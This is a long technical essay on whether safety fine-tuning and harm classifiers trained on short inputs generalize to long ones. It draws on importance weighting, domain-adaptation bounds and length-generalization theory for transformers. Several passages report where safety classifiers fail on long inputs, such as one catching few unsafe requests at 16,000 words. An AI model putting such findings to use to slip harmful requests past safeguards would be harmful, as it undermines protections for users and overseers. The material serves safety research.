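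They tested the new loss on two image datasets. One contained face photographs in four groups of very unequal size, the smallest with only 33 training images, and the groups were balanced in the test set. This setup is fairly close to the problem of length bands. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy but improved accuracy with the new loss, which beat weighted cross-entropy by up to nine points. The best results came from raising the weights to a power above one, whereas flattening uses a power below one. Flattening addresses noisy estimates from a few heavy examples, while the higher power addresses a network that barely responds to weights. A developer would need to know which problem is worse.

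Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiments on a smaller scale. The effect of the weights had again disappeared after about 230 passes. L2 regularization again restored part of it, but only when the classes were balanced.

Vo also added a test of real covariate shift, grouping cats and dogs as "animals" and cars and trucks as "vehicles", then varying the proportions within each group between training and testing. Weighting did not improve accuracy, but all three versions, including a control trained without any shift, scored about 50.3%, which is chance for two classes. Byrd and Lipton's similar networks told cats from dogs at least 80% of the time, so a score at chance on what should be an easier task suggests a fault in the set-up. The test therefore does not show whether weighting works under covariate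 shift.

### Do weights matter over a few passes?

Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, which may be too few for the importance weights to lose their effect. The most direct evidence comes from Byrd and Lipton's only language experiment, in which they fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it judged equivalent took over 100 passes to stabilize.

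At three or four passes, then, weights probably do change a model's behaviour. Whether they improve it is less certain. In a test with ten image classes, weighting raised accuracy on the reweighted test set early in training, and the benefit then wore off. This is encouraging, but there are reasons for doubt:

- **Faster fitting:** a current language model may fit a few thousand examples in far fewer passes than BERT needed.
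- **Limits on updates:** many training recipes cap the size of each update, which would cancel part of a weight of 22.
- **Different objectives:** reinforcement learning generates new responses as it goes, so the theory for a fixed, fully fitted training set doesn't carry over directly.

Some preference training also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. This could preserve the importance weights' influence much as L2 regularization does, but none of these studies tested it.

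### Repeating, discarding and collecting examples

A developer can also change the balance of lengths without using weights. The options all give the three length bands the same shares they have in deployment, but they differ a good deal in practice.

| Method | Examples per pass | Distinct long examples | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight them | 10,000 | 100 | A few examples dominate some updates |
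| Repeat longer ones | 20,250 | 100 | Each long example appears 45 times per pass |
| Discard shorter ones | 450 | 100 | 95.5% of the data goes unused |
| Collect new long ones | depends on how many | more than 100 | Someone has to write and label them |

Weighting an example and repeating it give the same average loss but train the model differently. A weight of 45 produces one large update, whereas 45 copies produce many smaller ones. The loss is recalculated for each copy, so later copies have little effect once the model has learned the example. Repetition also takes much more computing time, because the copied examples are the long ones. Both methods make the model more likely to memorize the hundred long documents.

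Discarding examples was more effective than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, their networks' predictions shifted lastingly towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the shift. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training with cross-entropy on a balanced subset was a strong competitor to their own method. Removing an example changes which points the network fits, so the final boundary can move. However, Byrd and Lipton recommend discarding examples only when the training set is sufficiently large, and 450 examples may be too few to teach a safety policy even on short inputs.

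Only new examples add information. If the developer collected 900 more inputs in the third band, the effective sample size would rise from about 1,560 to about 5,130, while the training set would grow by only 9%. The new inputs would also add different documents, tasks and kinds of harmful request, which reweighting the old ones cannot do. The training set has no inputs over 100,000 tokens to weight or repeat, so collection is the only one of the four that helps at that length.

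### Weights that developers already set

Developers implicitly weight examples when they choose how to average the loss. Each token that a language model learns to produce has its own loss. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch weights each example in proportion to its number of trained tokens, while averaging within each example first, then across examples, weights them all equally.

Averaging the loss per token already weights each example by the number of its tokens that count toward the loss. Suppose training covers only the responses. If a refusal has 25 tokens and a helpful answer has 400, the helpful answer gets 16 times as much weight, so a long document followed by a brief refusal would count for very little. If training also covers the input, one 30,000-token example counts as much as a hundred 300-token examples, but nearly all of that weight goes into predicting the document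 and hardly any into the decision to refuse. A developer who adds length weights to either scheme without correcting for this would get a different balance from the one intended.

No published study appears to apply length-based importance weights to safety fine-tuning. The closest work, *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025), concerns ability rather than safety. It sets each token's weight by comparing how confidently a long-context and a short-context model predict that token. Results improved across long-context tasks when every token received some weight. Weighting only a few tokens mainly helped with questions that depend on finding a passage, and it made the model worse at understanding short texts.

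The same idea might suit safety better than weights based on length. In the earlier medicine example, a model given only the question about the dose would assign the safe response a low probability, while a model also given the disclosure of self-harm should assign it a high one. Weighting examples by that difference would favour those where distant text changes the correct response, and would give little extra weight to other long inputs. This method would still need some such examples, and a model that already makes some use of the distant text.

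## What do domain adaptation bounds guarantee for long inputs?

Domain adaptation bounds guarantee almost nothing for long inputs if all the training inputs are short and the class of possible models is large. Such a bound is an upper limit on a model's error in use, given its error in training and a measure of how much the input distributions in training and use differ. It still applies at lengths with no training examples because, unlike an importance weight, it doesn't divide by the training probability. But the limit at those lengths is often above 100%.

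### The bound and its proof

The best-known bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers yes-or-no decisions, so here a model f either refuses or complies, and R(f; p) is the share of training inputs on which it makes the wrong choice. Let H be the class of models that training could produce. For every f in H,

R(f; q) ≤ R(f; p) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

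The middle term uses the HΔH-divergence, which depends on how often pairs of models disagree. Write D(f, f′; p) for the share of inputs from p on which f and f′ respond differently. Then

d(p, q) = 2 · max over f, f′ in H of | D(f, f′; p) − D(f, f′; q) |

λ = min over f in H of [ R(f; p) + R(f; q) ]

The divergence ranges from 0 to 2 and is large if some pair of models agrees on one distribution but disagrees on the other. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model achieves on the two distributions.

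The proof takes three steps. Let f* be that best single model.

1. If f is wrong about an input, either f* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R(f; q) ≤ R(f*; q) + D(f, f*; q).
2. By the definition of d, D(f, f*; q) ≤ D(f, f*; p) + ½ d(p, q).
3. Two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so D(f, f*; p) ≤ R(f; p) + R(f*; p).

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, because the two errors of f* add up to λ. No step assumes that the correct response stays the same, so the bound doesn't require covariate shift. If the rule that determines the correct response changed, λ would be larger.

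Total variation is a stricter measure than the HΔH-divergence because it counts every difference between two distributions, not only those that could affect some model in H. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses total variation to bound how much safety a model loses in later fine-tuning. The total variation penalty stays small there because the synthetic safety prompts closely resemble the original ones. Total variation reaches its maximum of 1 between a distribution of only short inputs and one of only long inputs.

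### A worked case

Suppose all training inputs are below 8,000 tokens and all inputs in use are above. Let H contain two models that behave identically on short inputs, but one refuses every long input and the other complies with every long input. They never disagree in training and always disagree in use, so the divergence is 2. For a model with a training error of 1%, even if λ is zero,

R(f; q) ≤ 1% + 100% + 0% = 101%

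Even a perfect training score would lower this limit only to 100%, and an error rate can't exceed 100%, so the limit gives the developer no useful information. A class that can represent a rule like "refuse anything above 8,000 tokens" contains such a pair, and large networks probably form such a class.

The bound can also be loose when training includes some long inputs. In the previous section's invented example, 10% of training inputs and 60% of inputs in use were over 1,000 tokens. Two models that disagree on exactly the inputs over 1,000 tokens make half the divergence at least 50 points, the difference between those percentages. With a training error of 2.3%, the bound's limit on the error in use is then at least 52.3%. But if the error rate at each length is the same in training and in use, the three length bands with training data contribute 13.4 points and the band without data adds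 at most 10, so the error in use is at most 23.4%, less than half the limit.

A limit of 101% guarantees nothing, but it doesn't predict that a model will fail. The bound has to cover every model in H at once, including the one that complies with everything, so it would be just as high for a model that behaved perfectly on long inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object to such bounds for this reason. A developer needs a limit for one trained model, and nobody chose the correct rule to make that model fail.

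The divergence is also expensive to estimate. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the bound gains a sampling term:

4 √( [2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] / m )

Here v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on product reviews using linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews from each category and δ = 0.05, the sampling term alone is 9.7, or 970 percentage points. Reducing it to ten points would take about 98 million reviews from each category. They acknowledge that they had too little data to calculate meaningful numerical limits. However, a rough estimate of the divergence tracked how much accuracy a classifier lost when applied to a different product category, so the theory may still help a developer compare training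 sets.

### Can one model be safe at both lengths?

λ is small only if some model in H responds correctly to both short and long inputs. A fixed safety policy doesn't ensure this, because H may contain no model that can apply the policy to 100,000 tokens.

λ is probably modest for harm stated outright, since chunking worked nearly as well on the longest inputs in *LongGuard* as on the shortest. A modest λ is less certain when the harm is spread over several distant passages.

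Testing any model in H at both lengths gives an upper limit on λ, because the best model in H must have a combined error at least as low. In *LongGuard*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard missed 16% of unsafe inputs and wrongly flagged 19% of safe ones at 256 words. At 32,768 words, it missed 31% and wrongly flagged 20%. If half the inputs are unsafe, its errors at the two lengths are 17.6% and 25.6%, so λ is at most their sum, about 43%. A bound that used this value for λ would be useless even if the divergence were zero.

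Labelling errors also raise λ. If 5% of short labels and 15% of long ones are wrong at random, the best model's measured errors will add up to about 20%. A more basic difficulty, noted by Ben-David and colleagues, is that estimating λ requires labelled target data. A developer with enough labelled target data wouldn't need to rely on the source data.

### Why a fixed policy is not enough

Short examples aren't sufficient even under covariate shift, where the same policy applies at every length, and with some model in H that can follow that policy. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* for a learner that gets labelled inputs from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target, in any quantity.

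Two possible policies treat inputs below 8,000 tokens identically. Above that length, one refuses burglary requests and answers harmless questions, while the other does the reverse. A learning method given labelled short inputs and unlabelled long inputs receives the same data under both policies, so it cannot tell which applies. On long inputs, any response that is right under one policy is wrong under the other. The model's error rates on long inputs under the two policies therefore add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

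Both policies satisfy covariate shift, and H may contain a perfect model for each, which would make λ zero. The general theorem is that, for any learning method and any sample sizes, there is a case with λ close to zero in which the target error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

A second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence aren't enough either. In its example, inputs are points on a line and each model is a single cut-off. The source points all have the label 0, and the target points, which lie between them, all have the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both sets, and the divergence is tiny because a cut-off can hardly separate the interleaved sets. But the best model for the source is wrong on nearly all of the target.

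By the original bound, a small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient. The covariate shift assumption can't replace either condition and adds nothing once both hold, so the paper calls it "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. A developer knows that the reversed policy is absurd, but that knowledge comes from outside the data, and a learning method can use it only if someone builds it in.

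The paper also warns against relying on importance weights. It describes two cases in which the learner sees identical data. In the first, weighting cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero. In the second, the correct response changes between source and target, and weighting raises the target error from zero to nearly 100%.

More unlabelled data helps under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which most of the required sample can be unlabelled. The total sample required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token inputs.

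### Making a model blind to length

If a large divergence is the problem, a developer could try to remove it by training the model to form internal features that look the same for short and long inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which this backfires.

In one example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere, so one rule works for both and λ is zero. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1, which removes the divergence. But numbers above 0.5 now have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and numbers below 0.5 have the opposite labels. Any answer a model gives for a number is therefore right in one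 set and wrong in the other. Its two error rates always add up to 100%, so λ has risen from 0 to 1, and lowering the source error raises the target error.

A length-blind language model could fail in the same way. In the earlier medicine example, if the features for the whole conversation had to match those for the dose question alone, they would lose the disclosure of self-harm. The model would then give both inputs the same response, which would be wrong for one of them.

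Truncating inputs is a crude form of length-blindness. The detector that Ronchetti audited is designed for inputs of at most 256 tokens. On a test for made-up answers, each input had a source passage followed by a question and an answer to check. Truncating to 256 tokens removed the question and answer from every input over 1,000 tokens, so the detector never saw the answers it was supposed to judge in those inputs.

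Matching features also causes errors if harmful requests are more common in training than in use. If the features have the same distribution in training and in use, the model must refuse the same share of inputs in each. When half the training inputs call for refusal but only one in 1,000 does in use, its error rates in training and in use must add up to at least 49.9%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum, but it gives only about 15% in this example.

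In their experiments on images of digits, accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations of feature matching and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) instead proposes matching features separately within each label. For safety training, this would mean matching the features of long harmful requests to those of short harmful ones, which requires labels for the long inputs or good guesses at them.

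### Lengthening the inputs in stages

Another option is to divide one large shift into several small ones. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied gradual self-training, in which a model moves through the shift in stages, labelling the unlabelled inputs at each stage and training on its own labels. They tested it on classifying students' sex from American yearbook portraits. A network trained on the earliest photographs was 98% accurate on that period and 75% accurate on the latest one. Self-training directly on the latest photographs raised the 75% to 77%, and self-training on the decades in order raised it to 84%.

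Their theorem covers linear classifiers. It assumes that some classifier separates the classes well at every stage, that the share of each class stays the same, and that no example has to move further than a distance ρ to match the next stage. This distance must be smaller than the margin 1/R, where R limits the size of the model's weights. If the loss starts at α₀, then after T steps with n unlabelled examples each,

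final loss ≤ β^(T+1) · ( α₀ + a term that shrinks as 1/√n ), with β = 2 / (1 − ρR)

Since β is at least 2, errors can multiply quickly. Training at 4,000, then 16,000, then 64,000 tokens takes two steps, so with a starting loss of 1%, the upper bound on the final loss is at least 8%, even with unlimited data. If each shift is half the permitted maximum, β is 4 and the bound is 64%. Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which the actual loss grows exponentially.

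Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication with addition. For networks whose output can't change abruptly when the input changes slightly, they proved that

final error ≤ starting error + O( TΔ + T/√n ) + a smaller term

where Δ is the average distance between consecutive stages. TΔ is the length of the whole path, which can't be shorter than the direct distance from source to target. Their first lemma gives a similar limit for the original model with no intermediate training. The new bound therefore shows that extra steps do less damage than the older theorem allowed, but not that they help. The evidence that they help comes from experiments, in which target error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

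Real training schedules lengthen inputs in stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training at 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and one million. This was general training on text, where the next token serves as the label, so the model didn't have to label its own data. Staged safety fine-tuning with checked labels at every stage would also keep errors from multiplying, but it would need long safety data, which is scarce.

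If the model labels its own data, the assumption of small shifts is doubtful. Going from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens makes three quarters of the input new. Whether that counts as a small shift depends on how the model represents the added text, and *LongGuard*'s results vary greatly between classifiers:

| Classifier | Unsafe inputs caught at about 1,000 words | At about 4,000 words | At about 16,000 words |
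|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| PolyGuard | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% |
| WildGuard | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% |

If WildGuard labelled 4,000-word inputs for its own training, it would mark 86% of the unsafe ones as safe, and the next version would learn from those errors. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard could label its own training data at that length with almost no extra loss.

*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also summarizes later work that recommends spacing the stages evenly between source and target. DeepSeek's first two length increases are fourfold and the last is about sixteenfold, but equal length ratios don't necessarily mean equal distances between distributions.

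Gradually mixing in more 64,000-token inputs wouldn't count as a gradual shift under Kumar and colleagues' theorem, because some inputs would still go from short to full length in a single step. Mixing in target images also didn't help in their experiments. The theorem also requires the share of harmful requests to stay constant from stage to stage, which a developer can arrange in training data but not after deployment.

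### What would make a bound informative?

The first possibility is to narrow the class of models. Theories of which rules transformers can learn may rule out some of the absurd alternatives. Rosenfeld and Garg instead keep the trained model fixed and search for a critic, a second model that agrees with it on the source and disagrees with it on the target. The critic must be a linear function of the trained model's features or output scores. If the true rule's disagreement with the trained model increases from source to target by no more than the worst critic's does, the target error is at most the source error plus the critic's increase in disagreement, plus a sampling term. With 1,000 labelled short inputs, 1,000 unlabelled long ones and 99% confidence, the sampling term is about 11 percentage points.

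Across 11 image datasets, the version based on output scores gave a valid limit for 99% of the shifts, compared with 12% to 30% for earlier methods that only estimate the error. It was valid for only 75% when training had deliberately made source and target features look alike. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that a poor search for the critic also gives a limit that looks tight but may be false. For long inputs, I suspect the limit would instead be too loose. If a model's features clearly reveal length, a linear critic could agree with the model on every short input and disagree on every long one, and the limit would again be near 100%.

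Labelled long examples help more reliably. Suppose training gives weight α to the error on long inputs and 1 − α to the error on short ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the resulting model exceeds the lowest possible target error by at most an estimation error plus

2(1 − α) · ( ½ d(p, q) + λ )

With the maximum divergence and λ at zero, this term is 20 points when α is 0.9 and 2 points when α is 0.99. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), which applies the result by analogy to robot models, notes that the divergence matters less as the model learns more from the target, although it doesn't shrink. However, a high α makes the model depend on few examples, which raises the estimation error.

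Testing a finished model takes far fewer labels than training one. If the model responds correctly to 300 long inputs chosen at random from actual use, its error rate on such inputs is below 1% with 95% confidence. This estimate doesn't depend on a divergence or λ, but it covers only the kinds of input in the sample.

The last possibility is an assumption about what added text can change. Suppose each long input x contains a short request c, the rest of the text never changes the correct response, and these short requests have the same distribution as the training inputs. By the same reasoning as in the first step of the proof,

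R(f; q) ≤ R(f; p) + the share of long inputs where f(x) ≠ f(c)

If the model is wrong on 1% of short requests and changes its response to 4% of them when text is added, its error on the long inputs is at most 5%, assuming the added text doesn't change the correct response. A developer can measure the changes without labels by running the model on both versions. The assumption is reasonable for a burglary question buried in unrelated encyclopedia articles, but false for a question about a medicine dose when earlier messages determine the correct response.

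## Can transformers handle lengths they never saw in training?

Transformers can handle longer inputs than they saw in training on some tasks but not others. For small transformers and simple symbolic tasks, researchers can now predict fairly accurately which tasks will work. If the same pattern holds for safety, a model trained on short inputs could learn to spot a harmful request anywhere in a long input, but might lose track of a permission that has changed several times. Applying these results to safety is an inference, and the proofs behind them leave out much of what makes real long inputs difficult.

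### Why a transformer is not an arbitrary function

The bound in the previous section had to allow for a model that behaves perfectly below 8,000 tokens and complies with every request above that length. A trained transformer is more constrained. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that, leaving position encodings aside, a fixed set of weights defines a function on inputs of every length. The same weights process the question about the neighbour's flat and a 100,000-token log, so training on the question partly determines the response to the log.

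That response can still be wrong. A transformer can count tokens, so in principle it could switch its behaviour at a threshold length. But the switch is an extra rule, and fitting short examples doesn't require it. Theories of length generalization therefore combine a limit on which rules a transformer can represent at all lengths with an assumption that training favours simple rules.

### Position encodings and longer context windows

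Attention compares the contents of tokens, so by itself it carries little information about their order, which is needed to distinguish "the tenant let the burglar in" from "the burglar let the tenant in". Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This restriction provides some information about order, and position encodings provide the rest.

Older transformers add a learned vector to each token for its position. If training stops at 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 is untrained. Most open-weight models now use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which takes the numbers that attention compares two at a time and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For tokens at positions i and j, one pair contributes to the attention score in proportion to

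cos( ω(i − j) + φ )

where ω is the pair's rotation speed and φ depends on the contents of the two tokens. Only the distance i − j matters, not the absolute position.

Distances longer than those seen in training still cause trouble. Suppose the slowest pair makes one full turn every 100,000 tokens. Training on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens covers angles up to 29 degrees, but an input of 64,000 tokens produces angles up to 230 degrees. According to *Jet-Long* (2026), attention scores become erratic at these unseen angles, and attention spreads over more tokens. *LeRoPE* (2026) reports that rotary models get sharply worse beyond their training length if nobody adjusts the positions.

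Developers can extend the context window in two main ways:

- **Slower rotation:** dividing every speed by eight brings the largest angle at 64,000 tokens back to 29 degrees. YaRN, a popular method, slows some pairs more than others. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) notes that these methods still need extra training on long sequences, and proposes removing the position embeddings instead.
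- **Renumbered positions:** *LaMPE* (2025) describes a method called Self-Extend, in which the nearest w tokens keep their own position numbers and more distant ones share a number in groups of G. A window of n tokens grows to (n − w)·G + w. With n = 8,000, w = 1,000 and G = 8, that is 57,000 tokens, but the position numbers no longer show the order of tokens within a group.

Some designs avoid the problem by reusing a short cycle of angles. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) found that doing this in layers that attend only to nearby tokens kept models stable beyond their training length.

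A model may already have trained on long inputs before safety fine-tuning starts. General training for DeepSeek-V4, for example, used sequences of up to a million tokens. A model like this has processed text at position 100,000 but may never have been trained to refuse a request there.

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) suggests that some familiarity with long inputs could carry over between tasks. A model trained on only short inputs for one task can handle longer ones if it is also trained on long inputs for a related task, but training on an unrelated task does not help. The researchers also fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a small language model on arithmetic and mazes, and checkpoints with more general pretraining did steadily better on longer problems. The experiments did not test refusal, but it might benefit in the same way if it depends on the same internal steps as finding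 and following an instruction in a long text.

### Early experiments on simple tasks

The early evidence was discouraging. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. Training strings had 10 to 21 digits and test strings had up to 40. Accuracy was close to perfect within the training range and poor beyond it, and increasing model size from 244 million to 64 billion parameters made little difference. The results were similar when the models had to work out the value of a variable in a short program.

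In another test, every string had 30 digits and only the number of 1s varied. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 1s were perfect in that range and no better than chance outside it. Since length was fixed, the difficulty came from the number of times the answer flipped between odd and even. By analogy, a conversation in which a permission changes ten times may be harder than a much longer one in which it never changes.

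Anil and colleagues also found that models with almost the same loss on training lengths could differ widely on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate. A developer who compares two safety fine-tuning runs on short prompts could choose the one that does worse on long inputs.

Zhou and colleagues then showed that failure isn't universal. They trained small transformers from scratch on seven tasks.

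| Task | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Near perfect at length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy a string with no repeated symbols | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string with repeated symbols | Fails |
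| Add two numbers | Chance once inputs are five or more tokens longer |
| Parity | Chance once inputs are five or more tokens longer |

"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" bases its explanation on RASP-L, a small programming language with no loops and almost no arithmetic on positions. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The paper conjectures that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs. On the counting task, models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all.

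The conjecture also led to ways to fix the failures. Adding matching labels to the digits and writing the answer in reverse order made addition simple enough for most models trained on more than 40 digits to handle 50. Models did better on parity when they wrote down the running answer in a scratchpad, an early form of the written reasoning that many current models produce before they respond. The original failures therefore depended partly on how the researchers presented the task.

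### A guarantee for tasks that counting can solve

A year later, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their theorem uses a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count earlier positions that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. Programs can use position only by looking back a fixed distance or by following a repeating pattern, such as every third token.

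For example, this program checks whether "ab" occurs anywhere in a string:

1. At each position, check whether the previous symbol is a.
2. If it is, and the current symbol is b, mark the position.
3. Count the marked positions so far.
4. Answer yes if the count at the end is at least one.

A C-RASP program works on a string of any length. The theorem shows when a learner will find an equally general solution. For each window size n, the learning procedure considers every transformer that gives the right output on all inputs up to length n/2. From these it picks one close to the simplest, according to a penalty on layers, attention heads, numerical precision, parameter size and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every n above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n.

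The proof works by elimination. The penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all those mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

These assumptions are far from ordinary fine-tuning:

- The learner fits every input up to length n/2, not a sample.
- It selects by the penalty, whereas real training adjusts weights step by step.
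- The positions use absolute encodings or none, not rotary ones.
- The theorem doesn't say how large N₀ is.
- The transformer multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the input length.

The last assumption largely removes attention dilution. If one token's score exceeds all the others by g, its share of attention in an input of length l becomes

l^g / (l^g + l − 1)

which approaches 100% as l grows, for any g above 1.

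Even so, the theory predicts how well small transformers trained in the usual way generalize to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues tested 17 regular languages, which are pattern-recognition tasks that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 tasks with programs and failed to on the other four.

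In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) have since given a method for deciding whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. Its predictions matched their experiments better than earlier classifications did. They note that tracking an AI agent's environment can be a task of this type.

### How long do the training inputs need to be?

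In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first bounds on how long training inputs must be for one- and two-layer transformers to generalize to longer ones. They show that, for any long input, there is a short one with nearly the same relevant statistics, such as the proportion of each token. The trained model and the correct model each give nearly the same output on both inputs. So if the two models agree on all short inputs, they must nearly agree on long ones.

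One of the resulting bounds for a single layer grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens contributes a factor of 10³⁰. This is an upper limit, and the length actually needed may be far smaller. Izzo and colleagues point out that no bound on average error can exist if short and long inputs use entirely different tokens. Chat questions and source code share tokens, but in very different proportions, whereas the theorem for average error assumes that the proportions follow the same pattern at every length.

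For larger classes of programs, the required length may be impossible to calculate. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a computable limit for a restricted class of two-layer C-RASP programs. But Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute such a limit for all two-layer C-RASP programs. They showed how to write a program that accepts some string only if a given equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide for every equation whether it has one.

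If a transformer rounds its numbers to a fixed precision even inside attention, a limit does exist, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the model. One example is a rule that changes its answer once a symbol has occurred 2^p times, which takes only about p bits to write down. With p = 13, the change comes at 8,192 occurrences. A rule that counted all tokens this way would closely resemble the absurd model that behaves well only below 8,000 tokens. Short training inputs can't rule out such a rule, so the guarantee for them depends on training tending to produce simpler rules.

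These are worst cases. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far, but describes a paradox: the theory has no computable limit, yet transformers often generalize quickly in experiments.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, consider the number and length of training examples together. Their transformers have fixed precision and no position encodings, and the examples are random strings over an alphabet of s symbols. Let C be a limit on the number of one-way steps, such as "an a has now occurred", that a string may need to go through before it reveals a difference between the trained model and the correct one. With N examples of length up to K, the error on longer strings is at most

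constant / (N · a), where a is the chance of at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s

The table gives the number of examples this formula requires when s = 4 and C = 10, as a multiple of the number needed with very long strings.

| Maximum training length | Examples required |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | no guarantee with any number |
| 10 | about 1,050,000 times |
| 20 | 72 times |
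| 40 | 1.8 times |

Doubling the length of the training strings from 10 to 20 saves far more data than the longer strings add, but going beyond 40 saves little more. In experiments on three families of tasks, small transformers also needed fewer examples when the training strings were longer. Henry and colleagues don't yet have realistic numbers for a particular model, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many long safety examples to collect. The formula does suggest that adding more short examples can be useless if none is long enough to show the behaviour in question.

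### Which safety checks does the theory cover?

None of these proofs concerns refusals. The classification below is an inference that treats each safety-relevant passage as a single symbol.

| Safety check | Symbolic counterpart | Does a C-RASP program exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Does any passage contain a harmful request? | Does "ab" occur anywhere? | Yes |
| Are all the warning signs on a fixed list present? | Has every symbol on a list occurred? | Yes |
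| Do details in distant passages match? | Are the two halves of the string identical? | No |
| Do scattered passages together amount to a harmful request? | No single counterpart | Depends on how they combine |
| Has the user withdrawn permission for good? | Is there an a with a b somewhere after it? | Yes |
| Is permission in force after any number of changes? | Which of two symbols came last? | No |

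**Existence** is the easiest case. If the question about the neighbour's flat is stated explicitly on page 40 of a report, the model only needs to recognize it and retain that information through the rest of the text.

**Composition** covers several problems. Suppose a user gives a neighbour's address in one message, says when she is away in another, and asks how to open her type of lock in a third. If the danger comes from having all three, the model can check whether each is present and combine the results. It can also handle cases where the order of the messages matters, provided the pattern is fixed in advance.

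Matching details across a long input is harder. Huang and colleagues prove that, for the tasks their theorem covers, processing the second half of an input requires at most C·log N bits of information about the first N tokens, where C is a constant for the model. Doubling the first half adds only C bits, far too few to record the new text exactly. The guarantee therefore does not cover a check that depends on comparing many details in one half with many in the other.

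The theory doesn't settle cases where the model has to follow a chain of references, such as "the flat I mentioned" leading to "my colleague's building" and then to an address. The closest experiment tested fine-tuned LaMDA models on tracing variables through a program, and they failed at greater lengths. Fu and colleagues also found that models refused far less often when they had to infer the harmful aim, but this happened with short prompts too, so length can't be the only cause.

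How hard it is to track the order of instructions depends on whether a change can be reversed. If a user tells an agent to stop deleting files and that instruction is final, the model only has to detect that permission was given and then withdrawn. If the user can grant and withdraw permission repeatedly, the model has to identify the latest instruction. This is the flip-flop task, for which no C-RASP program exists.

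A model could track permission by counting, treating it as in force whenever the user has granted it more times than they have withdrawn it. This works when grants and withdrawals strictly alternate. But if a user grants permission twice and then withdraws it once, the model would go on deleting files after the user said stop. If training conversations nearly always alternate, a model could learn this shortcut and still pass every short test.

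Developers may be able to replace a hard check with an easier one. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) shows that C-RASP programs can retrieve what followed the first occurrence of a symbol but not what followed the last. A policy of always following the developer's original rule should therefore generalize better to longer inputs than a policy of following the latest instruction. Where permissions have to change, the agent's software could restate the current ones at a fixed distance from the end of every input, so that the model only has to look there.

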